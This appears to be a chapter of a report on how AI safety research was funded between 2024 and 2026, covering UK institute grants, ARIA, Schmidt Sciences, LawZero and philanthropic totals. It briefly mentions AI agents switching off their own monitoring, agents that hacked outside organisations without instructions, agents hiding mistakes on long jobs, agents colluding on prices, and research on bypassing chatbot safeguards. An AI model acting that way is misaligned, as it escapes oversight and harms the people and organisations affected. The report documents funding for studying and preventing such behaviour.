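| Systemic AI Safety Grants | 2024 | About £4 million awarded | £200,000 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million offered | £200,000 | Enough for 25 at the largest award |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Over £27 million from all backers | £1 million | 60 |

### Systemic safety grants

The AI Safety Institute's first grants were mostly for studying the systems and infrastructure in which people use AI, rather than for making the models themselves safer. *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* set out this plan because the risks depend on those systems as well as on the models. For example, a model may work well in one hospital, but if every hospital relies on it, a single fault could disrupt them all at once.

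The government committed £4 million at first and planned to raise this to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. AISI ran the programme with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, which supports business research. Both are part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, a notice to researchers at Cambridge, described the awards as 12-month seed grants, with larger grants to follow.

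Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, reported on Granted AI's website that AISI had made 20 awards in a programme covering areas such as health care and energy grids. The awards totalled about £4 million, so nearly every project must have received close to the maximum. Larger awards were still only planned when the article appeared in March 2026.

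Only part of this money funds safety research in the narrow sense. Work on keeping a power grid running when its AI controller fails may qualify. But AISI had also invited proposals on how AI could manipulate public opinion, and on social bias in systems used for transport or the emergency services.

### What the 2025 renaming changed

That wider range of subjects shrank in February 2025, when the government renamed the institute and announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, concluded that AISI also no longer seemed to focus on the danger of AI escaping human control. AISI's later grants show that he was right about bias, but that the institute was still focusing on keeping AI under human control.

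AISI opened its Challenge Fund on 5 March, less than three weeks after the renaming. In SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, Hogarth, still AISI's chair, listed "ensuring human oversight over autonomous systems" among the problems the fund would address. According to Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*, its four priority areas were safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Safeguards mainly protect against people who misuse an AI system.

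AISI's grants moved closer to the risks in the extinction statement between 2024 and 2025, even though the institute dropped "safety" from its name. In 2024 a researcher could have applied for a grant to study whether an emergency call system misunderstands some accents more than others. In 2025 that researcher would probably have had to look elsewhere, while someone studying how to stop an AI agent from switching off its own monitoring had a better chance than before.

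Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told Meyer that the change could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", and that it was unclear who would deal with them. The change also weakened the government's earlier reply to critics of the Bletchley summit, because Clifford had counted bias as a safety risk.

When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) launched the Challenge Fund, it promised to prioritise innovations "that would not be realised without this support". This additionality test is hard to enforce, because every applicant has a reason to say that the work depends on the grant. Even if AISI applied it perfectly, the test would show only that the grants led to extra research, not whether the warnings prompted the grants.

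### How the Alignment Project pools money

The Alignment Project is much larger than either of these programmes. It pools money from AISI and other funders, so researchers can apply once instead of applying to each funder separately. Foundations without alignment experts can rely on AISI's. The drawback is that outsiders can't easily tell who paid for what.

The project began on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, UKRI and the Canadian institute among the first backers, not all of whom had to give cash. The project offers grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in Amazon cloud computing credits, and introductions to private investors who may fund alignment start-ups.

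In February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute, AISTOF and two other backers joined the fund. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the total at over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI supplied almost half of the additional £12 million and about a fifth of the whole fund.

The £27 million includes money from OpenAI and other funders, so it does not measure British public spending. The government disclosed OpenAI's share but not its own, and it is unclear whether the original £15 million included Amazon's credits. Adding the total to other funders' own figures, such as Canada's C$1 million for alignment grants, would count some money twice.

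Nearly all of the project's work fits the narrow definition of safety research. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out two problems: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

Some of the researchers come from fields far from AI safety. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information, which usually deals with people with different knowledge and goals, to AI. One of their subjects is what an AI system should remember. Developers can build a system that, unlike a person, forgets something on command, which may give them a new way to influence its behaviour.

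Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Many versions of a model can perform equally well in training but behave differently later, and it is hard to predict which version current methods will produce. Silverstein helped develop a method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers might be able to make the safer versions more likely.

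Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the project with Open Philanthropy, Transformer's main funder, which had funded about $12 million of technical work on alignment and oversight in 2024. The project's initial £15 million was worth about $20 million, a large sum for this part of the field. It was still less than Open Philanthropy's 2024 commitments to technical safety research as a whole, which Berger put at roughly $50 million.

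### Eight hundred applications for sixty grants

More than 800 teams from 466 institutions in 42 countries applied for funding. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. At most 7.5% of applicants were therefore successful.

The £27 million averages £450,000 across 60 projects, but individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The average in cash may have been lower. If the total includes £5 million of Amazon credits, for example, the remaining £22 million averages about £367,000 per project.

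Funding all of the 740 or so unsuccessful applications at £450,000 each would have cost about £333 million, roughly five times the AI Security Institute's (AISI) budget for 2025/26, but the good projects among them would have needed far less. The timetable in AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week between the application deadline and the first-stage results. AISI presumably rejected many proposals quickly because they were weak or off topic, though such a fast review may also have missed some good ones.

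AISI could probably have spent several million pounds more without lowering its standards much. It shortlisted 41 teams that received nothing. It had judged their ideas promising and planned for each team to spend four weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor. Funding all 41 at the average grant size would have cost about £18 million, though expert reviewers may have found serious flaws in some of the proposals.

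At the same average award, the £15 million available at launch would have paid for only 33 projects, so the money later backers added may have made the other 27 possible.

When the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the grants in February 2026, it planned to open a second round that summer. By August, AISI was saying on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no public reason, but lack of interest can't have been the problem. The cancellation makes it harder for newcomers to plan a career around alignment, since AISI's largest source of grants may not return.

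### Advising on the money and causing it to exist

Bengio and six other researchers sit on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The AI Security Institute says they guide the project's direction and research focus, while expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals. Such advisers can change which research a fund supports, but usually only after others have agreed to create it. Bengio's seat is therefore weak evidence that his warnings brought in the £27 million.

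It is more plausible that Bengio influenced the project through the 2025 edition of the international report on AI safety, which he chaired. The government cited it when launching the project as evidence of how quickly models were improving. But ministers had commissioned that report themselves, and they had other reasons for the project. They argued that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", meaning a lack of trust. AISI also had its own advocates for this research, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who called alignment "urgent and under-resourced" and had worked on it at OpenAI and Google DeepMind for years before the warnings.

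LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, received one of the 60 grants. This creates an obvious conflict of interest, which is relevant to whether AISI distributed the money fairly but not to why the fund exists.

### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Clifford chaired, funds high-risk research across science and technology. In 2024 it announced Safeguarded AI, a programme that Transformer reports is worth £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's total. Bengio became the programme's scientific director in August 2024, a more senior role than his advisory seat at AISI. But ARIA had already designed the programme and begun looking for researchers, so his appointment can't have led ARIA to create it either.

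The programme aims to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do, which ordinary testing can't provide. Under ARIA's approach, researchers would build a precise mathematical model of the setting, such as an electricity grid, and specify what must never happen, such as a blackout in a hospital. The AI would then have to supply a proof that its plan stays within those limits, and a separate program would check the proof before anyone carried out the plan.

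ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on formal verification (proving that software meets its specification) and category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics that can help combine models of different things). Other teams study how to fit such systems into society.

The main difficulty is that a proof covers only the model of the world that researchers wrote down. If their model of the power grid doesn't account for tired operators sometimes ignoring alarms, a plan could pass the check and still cause a blackout. Writing a complete specification is even harder for a system that talks to millions of people about anything they like. The method therefore looks most promising for machinery and infrastructure, where engineers already have good models, and less promising for general-purpose chatbots.

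The £59 million is the size of the whole programme, not the total of its awards. It is equal to about 4% of the £1.4 billion that DSIT planned to give ARIA between 2025/26 and 2029/30.

UKRI has a far larger budget than either ARIA or AISI, with £8.8 billion for 2025/26, of which £640 million went to EPSRC. UKRI's clearest support for safety research came through AISI's programmes, as a partner in the systemic grants and a backer of the Alignment Project. Adding those contributions to AISI's totals would count them twice.

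### AISI's budget and how much of it left the institute

In April 2025 DSIT (2025) allocated £66 million to AISI for 2025/26. Six months later, it set aside £60 million a year for AISI from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The Labour government thus kept Sunak's promise to continue investing, at slightly more than the roughly £50 million a year that Mian had described to MPs.

DSIT did not plan to expand the institute. It said the money was "to maintain current operations". With inflation at 2%, an annual budget of £60 million would buy about 6% less in the last of the four years than in the first. Over the same four years, DSIT planned to raise ARIA's annual budget from £220 million to £400 million.

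AISI's budget for 2024/25 to 2026/27 is about £176 million. If it had paid for all of the systemic grants, the whole Challenge Fund and all of the Alignment Project except OpenAI's £5.6 million, it would have given outside researchers about £30 million, or 17% of its budget. The true share must be smaller, because UKRI, Microsoft and the other funders paid for some of this.

The rest of AISI's budget still supports safety research. AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, who test new models for dangerous abilities, and much of that testing is research on preventing severe harm. The government also gets early access to models that companies would be reluctant to share with dozens of universities. But using AISI's budget as a measure of British research grants would overstate them by a factor of at least about six.

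### The extra £120 million and Nvidia's pledge

The plan to keep AISI's budget flat lasted a year. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for AISI, equal to half its planned budget for the four years to 2029/30. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists testing, research and technical standards as the purposes of the money, but gives no timetable for spending it and no sum for outside grants. If AISI received the money evenly over three years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

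The money was part of a package of more than £700 million for AI. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the package also included £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. The unit is meant to address a risk close to one of the main fears of 2023, but it will monitor systems and handle incidents rather than fund research. A further £165 million was for biosecurity, including a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats.

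Recent events explain the timing of the funding increase better than the 2023 warnings do. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the increase to 2026 security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing that had pressured governments to act. A year earlier, more than two years after the warnings, ministers had been content to keep AISI at its existing size.

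Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI, made its own pledge on 14 October, two weeks before the budget. It promised British researchers $50 million of computing a year for five years, mainly for work on the safety of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). The beneficiaries include BOLD, a laboratory led by Oxford; SOFAIR, a project led by University College London; and Imperial College London.

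Nvidia promised $50 million a year, about £37 million at October's exchange rate, which is as much as AISI's three grant programmes had offered in total. But EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) stressed that Nvidia is providing computing capacity, not grant payments. The pledge may also cost Nvidia less than $250 million, if that figure reflects what customers would pay for the computing. A laboratory can use the computing capacity to run thousands of tests on AI agents, which few universities could otherwise afford, but it still needs other money to pay the researchers who design the tests.

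## Schmidt Sciences and grants to the researchers who gave the warnings

Several of the researchers who spoke out in 2023 later received grants for AI safety work. Most of these grants were small, and most came from donors who were already funding the field. The main exception is LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025. Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million in September 2026. Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, has also supported Bengio. However, its main safety programme chose a well-known sceptic as well, and by November 2026 the programme was late in announcing its latest awards.

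### From AI2050 to AI Safety Science

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was paying for AI research before the warnings. In 2022 he and his wife committed $125 million over five years to AI2050. The programme asks researchers to imagine that by 2050 AI has been hugely beneficial, and to work on what would help society get there. In December 2024 Schmidt Sciences named 25 more fellows, who were to share up to $12 million (Schmidt Sciences, 2024). AI2050 covers a wide range of problems, so its total is a poor measure of what the Schmidts spent on preventing catastrophes.

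AI Safety Science is narrower and much smaller than AI2050. Schmidt Sciences announced it on 11 February 2025, with $10 million for 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. The total was less than the maximum available to that one class of AI2050 fellows, and under 2% of the philanthropic giving that Manifund lists for 2025.

Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) argued that the field lacked a basic science of testing large language models. An existing benchmark might show, for example, that a model refuses 99 dangerous requests out of 100, but not why it refuses them or whether it would still refuse if someone reworded them. Universities also lacked the resources to contribute much, so the Center for AI Safety offered the grantees computing power and OpenAI gave them access to its models.

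Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, said that philanthropists, AI companies and governments were all underfunding this research. The programme's grants of $370,000 a project could do little to change that, but the computing and model access were worth more to a university team than the size of the grants suggests.

### Attacks, hackers and a sceptic

Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University is studying why an attack designed for one AI model often works on others too. The university's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* notes that his 2023 research showed how to get round the safeguards in ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. If attacks spread because companies use similar safety training, a company that trained its models differently might be much harder to attack, but no company can solve the problem alone if the cause is that all models learn similar patterns from similar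 data.

Adams (2025) reported in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* that two projects went to the University of Illinois. Kang would measure how well AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks. This question became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked outside organisations without explicit instructions to do so, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*.

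Li would build a virtual environment in which algorithms automatically attack AI systems, and use it to find out how much access to a model each kind of evaluation needs. Outside testers can often only send a model questions and read its answers, so they may miss weaknesses that they could find by inspecting its internal workings. Li's results could help governments decide what access to demand from companies. They are also relevant to the programme itself, because its grantees relied partly on access that OpenAI chose to give, and Kolter sits on OpenAI's board.

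The 27 grantees included both Bengio and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*, who is known for doubting extreme claims about AI. Narayanan's inclusion implies that applicants did not have to share Bengio's fears. Schmidt Sciences wanted methods that would make models less likely to "cause harm, make errors or be misused", and a researcher can work on errors and misuse without believing that AI might kill everyone. Including sceptics is good for the science, because a test showing that a model is dangerous is more convincing when a sceptic helped to design it. But it also means that some of the $10 million may have gone to work that counts as safety research only in a broad sense, and that the grants were not simply a reward for raising the alarm.

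### Why Schmidt funded it

Schmidt's stated reason was similar to the concerns raised in 2023. He said that as AI advances it might act "in ways that contradict human values and interests", though he thought this was avoidable. In a January 2024 Wall Street Journal article, which Adams quotes, he wrote that developers refine a model by repeatedly checking how close it comes to the correct answer, but that human values were still difficult to encode. A question such as how frankly a chatbot should talk to a frightened patient has no correct answer to check against.

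Schmidt Sciences called Bengio a "godfather of AI" in its announcement but did not mention his warnings. The warnings may still have influenced what Eric Schmidt funded. Within seven months of the extinction statement, he had contributed to the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund and partnered with OpenAI on its Fast Grants, both of which focused much more specifically on safety than AI2050 did. But AI companies had launched both funds, and the new models of 2023 could also explain his shift toward safety.

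The $10 million is only part of the foundation's safety giving. Schmidt Sciences was one of LawZero's first donors and backs Britain's Alignment Project. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it was among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation that secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025.

### Three calls and no announced awards

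Schmidt Sciences now calls its safety programme the Science of Trustworthy AI. It has added a second group of 21 projects on inference-time compute, the computing a model uses to work through a problem before it answers. Manifund dates these awards to early 2026 from university announcements, because Schmidt Sciences published neither a date nor a total. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports that one award under the programme's new name was for $300,000. Aylin Caliskan will use it to study when language models, like people, reason towards a conclusion they already favour. If all 21 awards were that size, the second group would total about $6.3 million.

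For the next round, Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for grants of up to $1 million, or of $1 million to $5 million, each lasting one to three years. The largest possible award was half the cost of the entire first group. The subject also moved closer to the 2023 warnings. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* gives the first aim as finding out why models still learn goals that fail under pressure, in unfamiliar situations or over long interactions, despite current safety training. For instance, an agent might report its mistakes honestly in every short test but start to hide them on a job that takes a week.

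Schmidt Sciences ran two other calls in 2026, one on interpretability and one on the safety of many AI agents working together. It ran the second jointly with Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm, Britain's ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Agents that are safe on their own may become unsafe when they interact. For example, two shopping agents that each obey the law might learn to keep prices high without any human telling them to. The funders together offered up to $10 million, only part of it from Schmidt Sciences. Non-profit institutions anywhere in the world could lead a project, but companies could take part only as partners, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*.

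All three calls had closed by 9 August. Schmidt Sciences had promised decisions on the first two in the summer and on the third in the autumn, but by 1 November it had announced no awards from any of them and had removed every AI opportunity from its website. Belinsky had left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, midway through the period for choosing the first winners, and Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor. His departure may explain the delay, though Schmidt Sciences has not said so.

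Manifund estimates that Schmidt Sciences will give $20 million for AI safety in 2026, twice as much as in 2025. Four awards of the maximum size would be enough to reach that total. If the foundation doesn't make those awards until 2027, it could give less in 2026 than in 2025.

### Grants for particular people

Other grants went to particular researchers, which makes it easier to ask whether their concern about AI led to the project. Whether that concern brought in a new donor is a separate question.

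| Project | Funder | Amount | Did the researcher's concern create the project? | Had the funder paid for AI safety before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton's public work | Good Ventures | US$700,000 | Yes | Yes, since at least 2017 |
| LawZero, at its launch | Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and others | About US$30 million | Yes | Mostly yes |
| LawZero, in September 2026 | Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million | Yes | Canada had, in much smaller grants |
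| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Packard Foundation | US$450,000 | Yes | Yes, through a fund set up in 2023 |
| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | Coefficient Giving | US$10 million at first | Yes, but its founder was not a leading voice in 2023 | Yes |

### Hinton's US$700,000

The gift to Hinton is the most clearly connected to a warning, but it does not pay for research. The University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) says it supports his work as a "high-profile global ambassador for AI safety" and lets him choose the events and conversations where he can do the most good. He does this work from the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which studies technology and society. Hinton talks about criminals and mass unemployment as well as AI taking over, and he wants the public to understand the dangers so that voters put pressure on politicians.

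Good Ventures was the main source of money for AI safety long before Hinton decided to speak out, but without that decision it would have had no warnings of his to support. Hinton had been speaking out for more than two and a half years, and had already reached millions of people through television and podcasts, when the university announced the gift in January 2026, so the money did not prompt his warnings.

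The gift may help bring in other money later. Roger Grosse, a Toronto computer scientist who also works on Anthropic's alignment team, said that Hinton's advocacy had given AI risks "a new level of public visibility" and that his reputation made the risks harder to dismiss. If Grosse is right, a gift of US$700,000 could lead a government to spend far more. That effect would be very difficult to prove, and for now the gift belongs under advocacy in any count of safety funding.

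Hinton thinks philanthropists are carrying too much of the cost. He said 99% of corporate investment goes into making models smarter and 1% into safety. Even if that is only a rough guess, it is far below the third that he and Bengio asked companies in 2023 to spend on safety.

### LawZero and its first donors

Bengio founded LawZero to build what he calls Scientist AI. Most AI companies are developing agents, which pursue goals by taking actions such as writing code or booking flights. A Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. It would be designed to understand the world and answer questions honestly, with probabilities and reasons that people could check. In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), Bengio said such a system would be much less likely to deceive or manipulate people because it would have no agenda. It could also supervise agents, like the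 guardrail Bengio hoped to build with his Canadian grant. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and a simple rule could block the action if that chance was too high.

Bengio said the work had made him more optimistic "by a big margin", though he admitted that few others who worry about catastrophic risk agree with him. One difficulty is that people could turn an honest predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve their goal. Bengio accepts that a safe method could be misused, and LawZero's board, which includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, is partly meant to help prevent this. The method also has to work before companies build agents too powerful to supervise.

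LawZero came directly out of Bengio's change of mind. Verdict's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero* quotes him as saying that it was "the result of the new scientific direction I undertook in 2023", after he saw how quickly private laboratories were advancing. His alarm led him both to sign the public statements and to change his research. He might have changed his research even if he had not signed, so the public warnings did not necessarily produce LawZero.

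LawZero opened in June 2025 with $30 million and a team of more than 15 researchers, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). It named its early donors as the Future of Life Institute, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The first three had funded AI safety before 2023, and Schmidt Sciences began that year. The community foundation manages charitable accounts for many wealthy people, so a donor new to the field may have given through it. The established funders might otherwise have given their money to another safety group, so LawZero brought less than $30 million in new money to the field.

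Open Philanthropy had been funding Bengio's safety research since 2017, when it gave $2.4 million over four years to the institute now called Mila, including $1.6 million for Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal. Good Ventures, which supported Hinton in 2026, records the same grant in *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms*, so it had supported Bengio almost six years before the pause letter. Open Philanthropy's *Mila AI Safety Research* describes another grant to Mila, of $2 million over two years.

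Funding for Bengio's AI safety research was already available in 2017, but he could use little of it. He told Open Philanthropy that he could productively spend $400,000 a year on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy (2017) gave him the full amount. At that rate, LawZero's first $30 million would have lasted 75 years. The main change by 2025 was that Bengio wanted to do much more safety research.

The early grant may also have influenced the warnings. Open Philanthropy hoped it would encourage Bengio's students to talk to people in the AI safety community, and expected Bengio to become a valuable member of that community. Perhaps this made him readier to take the danger seriously later. But six years of grants had evidently not alarmed him. By his own account, he only began to understand the possibility of catastrophe after ChatGPT came out, about three years before his interview with Goldman,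 when he thought about whether his children would have a future.

### Gates, Nvidia and two governments

The Gates Foundation, best known for its work on global health, was a less usual donor to LawZero. In *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, Hemmadi (2025) reported in August 2025 that LawZero would not disclose the size of the grant but had raised more than US$35 million in total. If all of the increase came from Gates, the grant was probably around US$5 million. LawZero (2025) said that the money would pay for safety benchmarks and algorithms, and that Scientist AI could also help with scientific research and drug discovery. Those uses could have appealed to a health foundation even if it wasn't very worried about extinction.

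Nvidia followed in July 2026 with a donation of computing resources for training and testing parts of the Scientist AI, as LawZero (2026) announced.

On 16 September, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026). Even at 70 US cents to the Canadian dollar, a conservative rate, the maximum is US$210 million, about six times what LawZero had raised by August 2025. It is also three times the C$100 million that Canada has promised its own safety institute since 2024, although Germany will pay part of the new money. Bengio's 2025 grant from the Canadian programme was C$100,000, one three-thousandth of the new maximum.

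The C$300 million is the maximum committed, not an amount already paid. LawZero was 15 months old at the time. To spend the full sum within five years, it would have to spend an average of C$60 million a year, more than its entire funding up to August 2025.

This is the best evidence that a scientist who gave the warnings brought in large-scale government money. If Bengio had not changed direction in 2023, neither government would have had LawZero to fund, and it is hard to imagine ministers promising so much to such a young organisation under an unknown director. But Bengio was already famous for inventing much of modern AI, which may have mattered as much as his warnings.

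The governments stood to gain something besides safety. Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reported that the money would pay for an office in Berlin and a partnership on "sovereign compute" in Canada. The partnership's aim was much like the one British ministers first had for their £100 million. A Canadian minister who mainly wanted to depend less on American technology could also have supported LawZero.

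### The Packard Foundation and the scientists' meetings

Bengio helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety as part of the 2023 warnings, so the project was itself one of the warnings. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, each for 12 months. The money helps bring leading scientists from different countries together to discuss the risks. Like Hinton's gift, it isn't research funding, though the scientists may agree on research that governments later pay for.

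Packard had already contributed to the AI Safety Fund that the Frontier Model Forum announced in late 2023, so the 2025 grant was not its first in the field. But Packard was not among the main safety funders before the warnings, and it is more likely than Good Ventures to have entered the field because of the events of 2023. The sums are small, however, and the second grant was half the size of the first.

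### A mathematician's institute

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, in July 2026. He announced he would work on AI safety at OpenAI, and in September he launched the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with an initial US$10 million from Coefficient Giving. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes the institute's plan to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco area for a semester to learn from the people building the most advanced models. The first full semester begins in January 2027.

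Tsimerman argues that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are used to working on problems of that kind. One such problem is how to work out, from the enormous list of numbers inside a neural network, what it has learned and how it makes decisions. Because he is in a hurry, the institute will sometimes skip peer review and publish lecture notes or blog posts instead. He told Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* that he would be "thrilled to be scooped".

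The institute clearly came out of his own concern, but that concern had been growing for about a decade, and his paper setting out ways AI could kill most or all of humanity dates from 2025. Hinton and Bengio may have strengthened his views but are unlikely to have started them. Coefficient Giving had already been funding the field for years. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the US$10 million as an example of how it had sped up its decisions, since it approved the money 12 days after its first conversation about the project.

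Schmidt Sciences spent about the same amount on its first 27 projects, and by November applicants to its 2026 programme had waited more than five months for news. An open competition gives little-known researchers with good proposals a chance they rarely get when a funder decides in 12 days. Coefficient Giving was relying heavily on Tsimerman's judgement, the reputation he had earned in number theory, and his ability to attract other mathematicians. It will be hard to tell whether the grant has succeeded until some of those mathematicians have finished their semester and decided whether to stay in the field.

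## The growth of philanthropic giving in 2025 and 2026

Private giving for AI safety grew much faster in 2025 and 2026 than in the eighteen months after the extinction statement. The funders that Manifund tracks gave about $566 million in 2025, and its forecasts for 2026 total about $1.85 billion. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the forecast, and attributes its growth mainly to faster AI progress and the prospect of many rich new donors. Much of the new donors' money would come from shares in AI companies, above all Anthropic.

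### What the funders gave and expect to give

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Its upper limit for all causes |
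| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Published grant recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | Its forecast for its first round |
| AISTOF | About $15 million | $40 million | Private communication with Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |
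| BlueDot Impact | Almost none | $11 million | Grants to 1 November, scaled up to a year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | About $10 million | A multi-year pledge divided by year |

Two smaller funders make up the rest of both totals.

Some of the forecasts are weak. Longview now says only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit founded in 2019, also funds animal welfare work, so AI safety is likely to receive less than the full $100 million. Astralis gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months, some of it probably in 2025, so the blank in its row makes the growth look larger than it was.

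The 2026 total also counts some money twice, because some of the funders it includes receive money from others. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field and now makes small grants, received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. Tallinn, Moskovitz and the old Long-Term Future Fund are among the donors in the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where donors share evaluators.

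Almost all the growth at the Survival and Flourishing Fund came from Moskovitz, who joined Tallinn as a second funder in 2026. Tallinn is paying for $34.1 million of the main round's grants, about what the fund recommended in the whole of 2025, and Moskovitz is paying for $29 million. (Tallinn also offered $10 million to Lightcone Commons, so his own giving may still have risen.)

### What Coefficient Giving's billion includes

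The $1 billion is not directly comparable with the $63.6 million that McAleese counted for 2024, so the two figures don't show a sixteenfold increase in two years. McAleese added up published safety grants, whereas the $1 billion is a forecast of commitments and includes computer security, training and other work to build up the field.

| Measure of Coefficient Giving's spending | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
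|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | $46 million | $157 million | No figure |
| Technical safety, security and building the field | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion forecast |
| Public records of its AI fund and its general catastrophic risk fund | No figure | $409 million | $287 million by autumn |

The first measure is closest to safety research funding in the narrow sense. It more than tripled in a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and the money went to more than 200 grants. On the second measure, which Coefficient Giving published in September 2026, commitments will have grown about sixfold since 2024.

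Much of the billion will also be spent after 2026. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, worth more than four times Britain's whole Alignment Project, is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist. Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three. If Coefficient Giving counts all three grants in full for 2026, they make up about $300 million of the year's commitments, though the recipients will need several years to spend the money.

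In the autumn, the grants in the public records for 2026 still totaled far less than the forecast, partly because the records omit the grants to Resolution and Redwood. Until the records are more complete, outsiders have to rely on Coefficient Giving's own account for most of the increase.

### Why the funders say they are giving more

In his March 2026 annual letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because his staff might spend their time helping to start organisations that could absorb more money later. Five months later, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in a single month, slightly more than in all of 2025.

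Emily Oehlsen, its president, gave two main reasons in September. One was that powerful AI seemed closer. Many experts had shortened their forecasts, and so had she, because of the rapid improvement in models, the rise of AI coding agents, the leading companies' revenue and her own daily use of AI. Berger had changed his mind similarly. He had worked mostly on global health at Coefficient Giving and at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important as his colleagues thought. He had also begun each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow.

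Oehlsen's other reason was that a wave of new donors may appear in 2027 or 2028. Safety organisations would need staff and plans in place to use the new money well, and hiring takes time, so she argued that a grant now is worth more than the same grant in two years. Part of the growth in 2026 was therefore a response to donations that other people expect to make later. Berger said Good Ventures was also "eager to accelerate" its own giving.

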